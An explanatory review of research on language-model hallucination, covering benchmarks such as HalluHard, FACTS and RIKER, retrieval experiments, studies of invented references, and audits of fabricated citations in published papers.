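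The questions about papers asked for the authors, their institution, the year, the journal or the DOI (a code that identifies a publication). One asked for the DOI of a real paper with six citations about people who donated plasma after having COVID-19. Another asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", a paper that doesn't exist. The questions about artworks asked for facts such as the artist, the year and the medium.

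The models tended to decline questions about invented works and to guess about obscure real ones. The subject area made no clear difference. GPT-5.2-thinking declined more often than GPT-5.2, especially on obscure works, but reasoning made the DeepSeek models decline less often. Models declined much more often on these questions than in the long answers, where they can leave out a doubtful point without mentioning it.

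Fan and colleagues' explanation is that an invented title has no consistent traces in the training text, so the model has nothing to base an answer on. An obscure real work has left a few traces, which make the question seem answerable but are often not enough to answer it. A guess also has some chance of being right. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls this a "dangerous middle zone", where the model fills the gaps with the most likely details.

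Several results from other studies fit this. Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed at a paper by Andrej Karpathy but not at one by Josh Batson. Both are real people, so the difference probably depended on whether the name was familiar enough. Calderon and colleagues found that models had stored some little-known facts but could not recall them, which is roughly what a "trace" would look like. Obscure facts were also the weakest category in the test by Şenol and colleagues.

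But that test counts against the other half of the explanation, because some models readily answered questions about invented things, which had left no trace in the training data. Whether a model declines such questions seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it.

The names may also explain some of the gap. Two of the invented items, "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" and "Mount Everbriar", sound like fiction, while "Surface 6", a real artwork, does not. A model could decline to answer questions about the first two because of how their names sound. The two published art examples also ask for different things, one for an artwork's dimensions and the other for the gallery that represents it. Neither question is among the listed templates, which Fan and colleagues say they used for both invented and real works so that nothing else would differ.

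The comparison would be fairer if researchers changed one or two words in the title of a real obscure paper and checked that no paper has the new title. The invented and real titles would then look alike, so any remaining gap would be better evidence for the traces.

The existing answers could be used to test another part of the explanation. If models guess because a guess might be right, they should guess a paper's year more often than its DOI, since a guessed year will sometimes be right and a guessed DOI almost never will. If they supplied DOIs just as readily, that would suggest the chance of being right has little effect on whether they guess. Fan and colleagues don't break their results down this way.

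For most users, models' guesses about real works matter more than their refusals to answer questions about invented ones, because students often ask about papers that few people have cited. They seldom ask about papers that don't exist, unless a chatbot has given them the title.

### What the demand for citations does to the rate

An unsupported claim can still be true. A model might correctly explain how the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, treats early dropouts, but get the last page number wrong when citing the original 1958 paper. Under the instructions published for legal claims, a claim fails if a single detail in its reference is wrong, or if it contains a single unsupported detail and is otherwise right. Fan and colleagues describe the research instructions as similar.

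In ordinary use, a chatbot can explain survival analysis without naming a source. HalluHard also requires it to cite a source for each factual statement, including those it may have learned from hundreds of pages without retaining any one of them. A citation can be wrong even when the statement is true, so the hallucination rate is probably much higher than the share of false statements in the same answers.

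But the extractor ignores claims without a citation, which can lower the measured hallucination rate. A model could disregard the citation instruction, cite only the few sources it can describe accurately, and get a low rate for an answer full of unsourced statements. Fan and colleagues sample the same number of claims from each answer so that models can't gain by writing less, but the sample still excludes uncited claims.

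Comparing HalluHard with LongFact, an earlier test of long answers, suggests how much the set-up matters. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family reduce the error rate on LongFact to about 1% without search, while GPT-5-thinking's rate on HalluHard's research questions was 87.3%. LongFact covers well-documented topics and accepts a claim if any search result supports it, whereas HalluHard asks about less documented material and requires support from the cited source. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require asking a model HalluHard's questions without demanding citations, then checking its claims against any reliable source.

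How much search helps also depends on the form of the answer. GPT-5-thinking with search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, where it only needs to find a page containing the right name or date. A long cited answer needs a suitable source for every claim, and it must describe each source without adding anything that isn't in the text.

For these reasons, an unsupported-claim rate of 84% is not the same as an exam score of 16%. Exams are marked by question, and students rarely have to show where they learned the answer. A student whose essay made the right argument but gave faulty page numbers would pass, while HalluHard would fail every claim with such a reference. HalluHard's average also mixes claims with whole responses, because in programming a single invented function fails the entire response.

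A low rate can also be misleading, because most answers may still contain an unsupported claim. At a rate of 29.6%, only about 17% of answers with five cited claims would be fully supported if claims failed independently ($0.704^5\approx 0.17$). The true share is probably higher, since failures are likely to cluster in the same answers.

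## What changes when the model is given the source

GPT-5-thinking with search scores 73 points higher in accuracy on SimpleQA than the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini without search. Search explains only part of that gap, because the larger model would also answer more questions correctly without it. SimpleQA's questions and answers are also public, so a search could turn up the answer key. It would be fairer to test one model on the same questions with and without a source.

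### The same questions, with and without the text

Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2024) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 in *RAGged Edges*. Fifty-six academics each supplied a CV. The model listed each person's degrees, jobs and publications twice, once given only their name and institution and once with the CV pasted above the question. Each academic checked the lists about their own career.

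Without the CV, 7% of the listed items were accurate and 55% were hallucinated. Most of the rest were unhelpful replies, such as a statement that the model had no access to the information. With the CV, 94% of the items were accurate and 2% were hallucinated. Feldman and colleagues call the increase in accuracy 18-fold, but their own table gives about 13-fold. The gain is so large because the model's training text contained almost nothing about these people. Few academics are famous enough for their job history to appear there often.

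In *GPT-only vs. GPT with RAG*, Cakar (2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 90 questions that a student might ask about courses at DHBW Heidenheim, a German university. The model answered with and without access to two course flyers and a module handbook. Access was through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches the documents and gives the model the passages that best match the question. The table shows how closely the model's answers matched the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

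| Source and difficulty of the questions | Without documents | With documents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module handbook, easy | 62 | 97 | +35 |
| Module handbook, medium | 58 | 93 | +35 |
| Module handbook, difficult | 52 | 88 | +36 |
| Computer science flyer, medium | 66 | 94 | +28 |
| Computer science flyer, difficult | 59 | 90 | +31 |
| Business informatics flyer, easy | 72 | 68 | −4 |
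| Business informatics flyer, medium | 74 | 63 | −11 |
| Business informatics flyer, difficult | 66 | 60 | −6 |

These are F1 scores, not accuracy. An F1 score usually combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, $P$, with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An answer can score well on this measure and still be useless. One question asked which field of study covers secure software development. Without documents, the model replied that this "is usually part of the degree program", which doesn't name a field. With documents, it named the Software Engineering course. If the second answer were the reference, the first would score 50, because each has 12 words and they share six. So a score of 52 to 62 on the handbook questions doesn't mean the model answered about half of them correctly.

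The measure may also explain why the documents seemed to make answers about the business informatics flyer worse. Three programme directors rated those answers without knowing which system had written them, and they preferred the ones written with documents. The difference was clear for easy questions (0.71 against 0.45) and tiny for the others. Much of the flyer's content is general, such as the advantages of alternating between study and work, so the model could write a reasonable answer without it, and neither system had much advantage. The handbook, by contrast, contained details that GPT-3.5 had probably never seen.

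A flaw in the design favours the system with documents. Both systems received the same instructions to use the retrieved text that followed, but the system without documents had no such text, which could have lowered its scores.

### FACTS: memory, search and documents

FACTS, a group of benchmarks from Google, tests the same models from memory, with a search tool and with a supplied document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, used a different set of questions for each:

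- The closed-book set has 2,104 questions, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls "trivia style". One asks for the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical. Wikipedia contains every answer, but five open-weight models all failed every question.
- The search set has 1,884 questions, many of which require several steps. Every model uses the same search engine.
- In the document set, the model receives a text of up to 32,000 tokens and writes a long answer using only that text.

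| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with search | Document answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 66.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

The models differ much less with search than without it. GPT-5 mini trails GPT-5 by 40 points when both answer from memory, but by only 10 with search. Across all 15 models, the gap between best and worst shrinks from 61 points to 24. A small model stores fewer facts, but this matters less if it can look them up. Doroshenko reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests in March 2026, scoring 79% from memory and 86% with search.

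The effect of search can be estimated for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not by subtracting one column from another, because the questions differ. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Flash had answered correctly without search, so its accuracy on the remaining questions was zero on that attempt. With search, it got 60% of them right. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller than 60 points, since Flash must have missed some of those questions by chance the first time.

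Search also affects whether a model that fails gives a wrong answer or declines to answer. Out of 100 closed-book questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got about 55 wrong and declined 14. With search, it got about 10 wrong and declined 17. GPT-5 mini got about 16 wrong and declined 68 closed-book, and got about 10 wrong and declined 22 with search. Its hallucination rate, the share of failures that were wrong answers, therefore rose from about 20% to 30%, although it gave fewer wrong answers.

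The document scores look surprisingly low for a task in which the model is given the source. One reason is that a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being supported, it will pass only about 74% of the time ($0.97^{10}\approx 0.74$). Answers that are too vague to be useful also fail.

The judges are another reason for the low scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each decide whether an answer sticks to the text, and the score is the average of their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers. Flash rejected 17% of the answers that the humans considered fully supported, and GPT-5 rejected 27%. If they were equally strict on the benchmark, a model that never strayed from the text would score only about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74%. The judges also passed many answers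 that the humans had rejected, so not all of their errors lower the scores. But these errors can hardly explain o3's 36%, because GPT-5 scored almost twice as high with the same judges.

### RIKER: documents with known gaps

Real documents make it hard to test whether a model invents an answer, since someone has to confirm that the answer isn't anywhere in the text. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this by inventing the documents. The test, called RIKER, works as follows:

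1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, and records which clauses each contract contains and which it lacks.
2. Templates turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear across them, so an agent who signs a lease may also have a staff evaluation.
3. The program writes questions from the database, which already holds the answers.
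4. Another program compares each reply with the stored answer, without a language model as judge.

About half of the questions need one fact from one document, and about 40% need facts from several, such as the number of leases a landlord has. The rest have no answer in the documents. Some of these are about a landlord and tenant who don't exist, with names drawn from the same pool as the real ones. Others are about a detail missing from a document, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct reply is "Unknown" or "N/A", and Roig calls any invented answer a fabrication.

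At 32,000 tokens, the first version had only about 11 questions without an answer, and the models answered each one eight times. GLM-4.5 never fabricated an answer, while Qwen3-Next-80B did so 41% of the time. The follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), used many more questions and found rates of about 1% for GLM-4.5 and 7% for Qwen, so Qwen's earlier 41% was mostly due to chance in a small sample.

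The follow-up covered 35 open-weight models. The next table shows each model's lowest fabrication rate at any setting. It also includes two newer models from Lewis (2026), *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
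| GLM-4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Median of the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.3% | 22.1% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning (June 2026) | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning (June 2026) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Among the 11 models Roig tested at every length, the median fabrication rate barely changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at 200,000. This only partly supports Roig's conclusion that fabrication rises steeply with length. Roig also concludes that even the best model exceeds 10% at 200,000 tokens. That was true of the models tested at that length, which did not include GLM-4.5 because it can't take in a text that long, but it was no longer true by June 2026. The results for old and new models seem comparable, since GLM-4.6 fabricated 69.5% of the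 time at 200,000 tokens in both studies.

A model can be good at finding facts in a text and still invent answers that the text doesn't contain. Llama 3.1 70B found 90% of the facts that were in a single document, but invented an answer to 53% of the questions the text didn't answer. A chatbot can therefore answer ten of a student's questions about lecture notes correctly and still make up the answer to an eleventh that the notes don't cover.

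People often try to reduce invented answers by lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words. In Roig's follow-up, the lowest temperature gave the fewest fabrications in only 47% of the combinations of model, length and hardware. At long lengths, it also made models more likely to repeat themselves endlessly.

RIKER's documents are neater than most real ones, and none are academic, so results on its templated leases may not carry over to a philosophy textbook. Roig works for Kamiwaza, which developed the test, and Lewis's firm produced its study in partnership with Kamiwaza, but the automatic scoring leaves little room for favouritism.

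### How an answer goes wrong despite the source

A system like Cakar's first cuts the documents into short passages (500 characters in Cakar's). It then converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The model receives the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and writes its answer from the question, those passages and what it learned in training. Errors can occur at any of these steps.

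The search can return the wrong passage. One FACTS question asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted a special status to the drug with the database number DB11978. The model first has to identify the drug. If it picks the wrong one, the next search may well return a real page with a real date, and the model will cite a reputable source for a wrong answer. On two-step questions like this, before the final selection, Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. This 8-point gain is small compared with Flash's 60, although the models were older and the figures don't separate bad searches from bad reading.

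Irrelevant text next to the right passage can also cause errors. Feldman and colleagues found faults in 21 of the 168 answers that GPT-3.5 wrote when given a CV, and in eight of these the model had continued into the wrong section of the CV. When asked for one academic's education, it correctly listed three degrees, then added seven jobs for a total of ten items. It had apparently treated the instruction to list "no more than 10 items" as a target. All seven jobs were real, so a reader would notice the mistake only by rereading the question.

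A passage can be about the right subject but lack the answer. One participant's CV left the work history section empty. GPT-3.5 invented ten jobs, from a volunteer post in 2006 to a current research position, and made them believable with details from the person's education and publications. Such a false answer can be more convincing than one produced from memory because some of its details are true.

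RIKER tests the same weakness on a larger scale by asking about clauses that are missing from the documents. At a context length of 32,000 tokens, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, though this figure also includes questions about people who don't exist. Models may be especially likely to invent a pet deposit for a lease that doesn't state one when other leases in the collection do.

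Feldman and colleagues write that a model can also go uncorrected when the source contradicts what it learned in training. The evidence for this is weaker. Their experiment didn't test it, because the participants had supplied accurate CVs. Their example comes from GDELT, a project that monitors the world's news. When a Chinese spy balloon drifted over the United States in February 2023, models that translated and summarised the reports often described the balloon as something more advanced, such as a hypersonic spy plane. The suggested explanation, that years of news about Chinese technology outweighed the article itself, is plausible, but nobody published a count of how often this happened.

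RIKER can't measure such conflicts, because its landlords are invented and a model has no prior knowledge of them. A model that answers from memory instead of the text is also sometimes right, as with the document that misdated the founding of Google. Current models may handle conflicts much better than those of 2023. Testing this would require changing known facts in a document and counting how often the model reports the changed version.

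Finally, the model may fail to find or read an answer that is in the text. When the question needed only one document, GLM-4.6's accuracy fell from 94% at 32,000 tokens to 53% at 200,000. Qwen3.5-397B's fell only from 99.1% to 95.4%. It therefore failed on almost 5% of the questions whose answer was in a document, but invented an answer to only 0.3% of the questions that had no answer there. Lewis doesn't report how many of the failures were false answers and how many were a mistaken "Unknown", which would do less harm.

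As the input gets longer, accuracy falls more on questions that draw on several documents. In Lewis's tests, average accuracy on these questions fell by about 26% between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, compared with about 10% on questions without an answer. A model counting a landlord's leases gets the total wrong if it misses even one. The same is true when a student asks how many of 40 uploaded articles used a control group.

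Layout, as well as length, can make a model misread a text. One of the CVs gave each job's dates after a long description, next to the title of the following job, and GPT-3.5 matched the dates to the wrong job. Tables and footnotes in academic texts could cause the same mistake.

### One textbook question, three conditions

Suppose a biology student asks how many round and how many wrinkled peas Gregor Mendel counted in the second generation of his experiment. The answer is 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of about 3 to 1.

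Without the chapter, the model has to recall the numbers. They appear in many textbooks and on many websites, so a current model will probably get them right, and the chapter would add little. If the student instead asked about a class experiment that only this textbook describes, the model would have nothing to recall. It could still easily produce two numbers in a ratio of 3 to 1, and that ratio would make them convincing to the student.

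With the right chapter, the model can copy the answer from a table of Mendel's results. The main risk is that it reads the wrong row, since the same table would also list 6,022 yellow and 2,001 green peas, which are in nearly the same ratio as the correct row. Such a misreading is unlikely because a single chapter is short. If the student uploads the whole book to a system that cuts it into 500-character passages, a passage may contain the numbers but not the headings that explain them.

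Suppose the chapter explains the ratio and gives the counts for yellow and green peas, but not for round and wrinkled ones. The best reply is that the chapter doesn't give those counts. The model may instead supply 5,474 and 1,850 from memory. These numbers are correct and would satisfy most students, but the answer would fail the FACTS document test. A student who cited the chapter for them would be citing a source that doesn't contain them.

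The model may also answer 6,022 and 2,001, which are the chapter's counts of yellow and green peas. This is the worst outcome, because a student who searches the chapter for those numbers will find them. Invented numbers, such as 750 and 250, would be easier to catch because they aren't in the text. Asking the model to quote the sentence it relied on would expose the error, provided it copies the sentence accurately.

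## Invented references: tests of models and audits of published papers

A student can check a number against an open chapter, but when a model cites an unfamiliar work, the student first has to find out whether it exists. A database search usually shows whether it does within minutes, so researchers can count invented references far more easily than content failures.

### How often models invent references

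The best-known early figures come from *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers of the kind US universities set for first-year students, and requested at least five scholarly sources for each. ChatGPT did not normally search the web at the time. They looked up all 636 references and counted a reference as real if its title and authors roughly matched an existing work. By that standard, GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. GPT-4 cited almost twice as many works per paper, so invented references per paper fell less steeply, from about 2.9 to 1.8.

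Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, tested 13 newer models, most of them released in 2025. They asked each model for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science, which produced about 332,000 usable references. A program searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted the reference as invalid if it found no close match. People rechecked 400 of the references it had counted as invalid and agreed with the program on 392.

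| Model | References with no matching title |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| Qwen3-Max | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95% |

The ranking partly depends on which works the models listed. Of the references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, so a model that lists mostly older, famous papers will do well on this test. The prompt also worsened some models' results. Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, mostly because it had combined the titles of example papers in the instructions.

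Xu and colleagues ran the test with and without web search and found no consistent difference. But they reached the models through an intermediary and warn that its search setting may not have activated each company's own search tool, so their results are weak evidence that search doesn't help. In HalluHard, a working search tool sharply reduced the number of faulty references.

The rate of invented references also varies by subject, even within one discipline. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in June 2025 for six literature reviews on mental health. They don't state whether it could search the web. Of its 176 references, 35 (20%) did not exist. The share was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which far fewer researchers study.

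Asking a narrower question had no consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, the review of digital treatments had a higher share of invented references than the general overview (46% against 17%), but for body dysmorphic disorder it had a lower share (24% against 32%). GPT-4o wrote only one review for each prompt, and invented references probably cluster within reviews, so the sample is closer to six independent observations than to 176.

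Other medical tests give very different rates. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the default version of ChatGPT-5 answered questions based on orthopaedic guidelines and invented 195 of 2,736 references (7%). *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports 27% for GPT and 50% for Grok in neurocritical care, a small specialty. GPT-5's rate in GhostCite was seven times its rate in the orthopaedic test, so a model's rate of invented references means little without the task and the subject.

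### Stricter demands

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models gave no formal citations in any of 3,030 answers when the prompt didn't ask for them. Whether a model gives references therefore depends heavily on whether the user asks.

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write a total of 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, but without such requirements the systems made unsupported claims more often. All four products can search the web, so it is hard to tell how much of their output came from memory. The sample is also small, with an average of nine documents per system.

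In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave 144 academic questions to four models without search and requested a paragraph with five references for each question. A program could confirm 38% of Claude Sonnet's references and 24% of GPT-4o's. When the instructions limited the references to a recent period, typically the last five years, these figures fell to 12% and 2%. Almost every reference still had a date within the period, so a check of dates alone would have passed them.

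The program classed many of the references it could not confirm as "unresolved". People checked 35 of these and found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, while 15 remained unclear.

Claude's share of confirmed references rose to 48% when the prompt asked for a broader survey with eight references instead of five, so a longer list is not necessarily less accurate. The date limit probably lowered accuracy more, because it excluded the older, much-cited works that the models were most likely to cite correctly. This explanation also fits the results by year in GhostCite.

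### What search can and cannot fix

A model with a search tool may still copy a reference inaccurately. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 real papers and asked for complete bibliographic entries. Each model had its own company's search tool switched on, but only 51% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy on individual details was 28 percentage points lower for new papers than for highly cited ones, a gap that should have been much smaller if the models had simply copied what they found.

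Most of these errors are in references to real works rather than invented ones. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78% when a separate program fetched the official record and the model revised its entry to match.

Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind go further by not letting the model write the reference list. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a typical design. The system retrieves real papers and labels them, the model writes an answer using the labels, and ordinary code rejects any label that doesn't belong to a retrieved paper. The code then builds the reference list from the database. Tay checked 100 references from the two tools and found no invented ones, although some had minor errors. Finding none in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A real reference may also fail to support the sentence it follows.

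### Anatomy of an invented reference

In the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine, part by part, a reference that a model generated during a 2025 study.

| Part | The reference gives | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, Abel and Weisz | Three real researchers who have published together |
| Title | "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions" | No such article, though the authors have used some of these words in real titles |
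| Journal | Annual Review of Clinical Psychology | A genuine journal |
| Year, volume and pages | 2022, volume 18, pages 351–378 | A plausible combination |
| DOI | A code that begins like the journal's other DOIs | No publication |

Most parts of this reference follow patterns that a model can learn. The first author has published on single-session treatment for teenagers, so the name fits the topic, and the co-authors are plausible for that author. The journal publishes one volume a year, so the year determines the volume number. But the last digits of a DOI can't be worked out from the topic, so a model that has not memorized them can only guess.

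The DOI in an invented reference often belongs to another article. In the reviews that GPT-4o wrote for Linardon and colleagues, 33 of the invented references had a DOI. Of these DOIs, 21 led to real but unrelated articles and 12 did not work. A reader who sees a journal page may assume the reference is real, so the title on the page needs checking too.

Xu and colleagues found a cruder invention in a 2025 conference paper, which cited an article on watermarking that nobody could trace, credited to "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering". Walters and Wilder found that 57% of the book chapters GPT-3.5 invented were credited to books that didn't exist either, whereas only 2% of its invented articles named an invented journal.

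The boundary between an invented reference and a damaged one is not always clear. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found that a dental journal had credited him with an article in Nature. The title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) he had written in 2021, but the reference named the wrong journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was a corrupted suggestion from a language model. The dental journal has since corrected it.

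Studies differ on whether a reference with a real title but false authors counts as hallucinated. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, so such a reference passes. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counts a reference as hallucinated if its author list is substantially wrong.

### Asking the model who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), proposed a way to detect invented references without a database:

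1. Take the title of a work that the model has cited.
2. Ask the same model who wrote it, several times, in separate conversations so that it can't see its earlier answers.
3. Compare the lists of authors. If they largely agree, the work probably exists. If they differ, the model probably invented it.

The method relies on how models store references. The title of a well-known paper appears next to the same authors in many bibliographies, so the model will usually give the same names each time it is asked. An invented title has no such repeated pairing, so the model may give different plausible names each time. Agrawal and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent authors for invented references but often recalled who wrote the real ones.

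If a real paper is obscure, the model may name different authors each time, and the check will then flag the paper as invented. The check can also miss an invented paper if the topic has one obvious expert, because the model may name that person every time. Schleider's name might well recur in this way for the invented review of single-session treatments.

Comparing several models' answers can also help identify accurate references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, only 16.5% of all references were accurate, but 95.6% of those that at least three models gave were accurate. This filter probably favours famous works, which a student could have found easily anyway.

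Asking a model directly whether a reference is real works badly. Xu and colleagues showed 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the models classified only 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best, ERNIE, scored 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the valid references. Results this far below chance suggest that the references were unusually misleading, so the models might do better on an ordinary reading list.

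### Two audits of published papers

Authors can catch invented references before they publish, so the test results don't show how many reach the literature. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter in The Lancet. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team examined references with identifiers in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. A program compared each reference with the record for its identifier. If the two disagreed, the program searched four databases for the cited title and counted the reference as fabricated only if none of them contained the work.

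The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026, a tenfold increase since 2023. The twelvefold increase cited in news reports is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from 4 in 2023 to 51 in late 2025.

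Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, put the number much higher, at 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone. They examined papers from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). Their program searched for each cited title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar.

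Unlike Topaz's team, they did not try to decide which individual references were inventions. Some references had failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors, obscure journals or faulty software. Zhao, Wang and colleagues treated the unmatched share in November 2022 as a baseline and attributed any later increase to language models. If $R_t$ is the number of references in month $t$, and $\epsilon_t$ is the increase in the unmatched share since the baseline month, the estimated number of invented references is

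$$N_t = R_t\,\epsilon_t.$$

For arXiv in August 2025, the increase was 0.39 percentage points. Multiplying this by roughly 860,000 references gives the published estimate of 3,353 for the month. The data ended in August, so the researchers fitted a growth curve to project the rest of the year. The total of 146,932 is therefore much less certain than such a precise figure suggests.

### Why the totals differ

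| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from PubMed Central | 2.5 million from four repositories, including a 10% sample of PubMed Central |
| References | 97.1 million with an identifier | 111 million, less the 18% without a title |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| What they count | Individual references that no database contains | The increase in unmatched references since November 2022 |
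| Result | 4,046 found in just over three years | 146,932 estimated for 2025 |

Coverage explains only part of the difference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's team found there in three years. That is 0.27% of references, or one in 370. The rate from Topaz's figures for late 2025 is roughly 20 times lower, at about one in 7,600 checked references.

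Much of the remaining difference between the two audits probably comes from which references they checked. Topaz's audit left out about 29 million references, or 12 per paper, because they had no usable identifier. Publishers often add identifiers by looking up the cited work, which fails if the work doesn't exist, so invented references are probably much more common among those the audit skipped. The two audits would agree if slightly more than 1% of the skipped references were invented, which is believable.

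The two teams also handled false alarms in opposite ways. Topaz's team tried to remove them one by one, and 91% of its flags were correct, so around 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may be real works. Such strict filters also tend to discard some references that really are invented.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues left the false alarms in and subtracted the baseline. This works only if the false-alarm rate stayed constant after 2022. If authors began citing more works that databases cover poorly, the method would count some of those works as invented. The researchers guarded against this by excluding rarely cited journals from the PubMed Central data. According to the paper's supplement, students also searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each repository, and the share that didn't exist broadly agreed with the method's prediction.

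Other choices lower their estimate. A real title with invented authors counts as a match, and so does a missing work with at least three citations on Google Scholar. On balance, 4,046 is best read as a minimum for one archive, and the larger estimate is probably closer to the scale of the problem.

With Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, Naddaf and Quill screened about 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65, or about 1.6% of the 4,000, cited a work that didn't seem to exist. If the same rate held for all 7 million or so scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would be affected. This rough estimate counts affected publications rather than individual invented references, and it leaves out any problems in the 3,900 or so publications that weren't checked by hand.

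### Language models, paper mills and human error

People cited non-existent works long before ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and had assistants check every suspicious reference by hand. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers contained an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier average of 0.89% reflects ordinary mistakes, and these continued at the same rate, they would account for more than half of the 2025 figure. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, apparently because authors had copied it from a website's "cite" button.

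In the biomedical audit, ordinary mistakes explain much less. Even if language models caused none of the fabricated references in 2023, that year's rate of 4 per 10,000 papers, held constant, would account for only 8% of the late-2025 rate. Xu and colleagues' baseline is higher partly because they also count real papers cited with badly wrong titles.

Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, are harder to separate from language models as a source of fabricated references because a mill can use a model. Topaz's team found signs of mill activity, including 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. On arXiv, too, the increase came mainly from papers in which at most a tenth of the references were unmatched. This looks more like authors accepting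 a few suggested references without checking them than like wholesale fabrication, although a careful mill could produce the same pattern.

Direct evidence also links invented references to AI writing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran AI-text detectors on arXiv abstracts and found that fields with more AI-like writing had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. The same relationship held for individual papers. However, such detectors make mistakes, and a model that polished an abstract did not necessarily supply the references.

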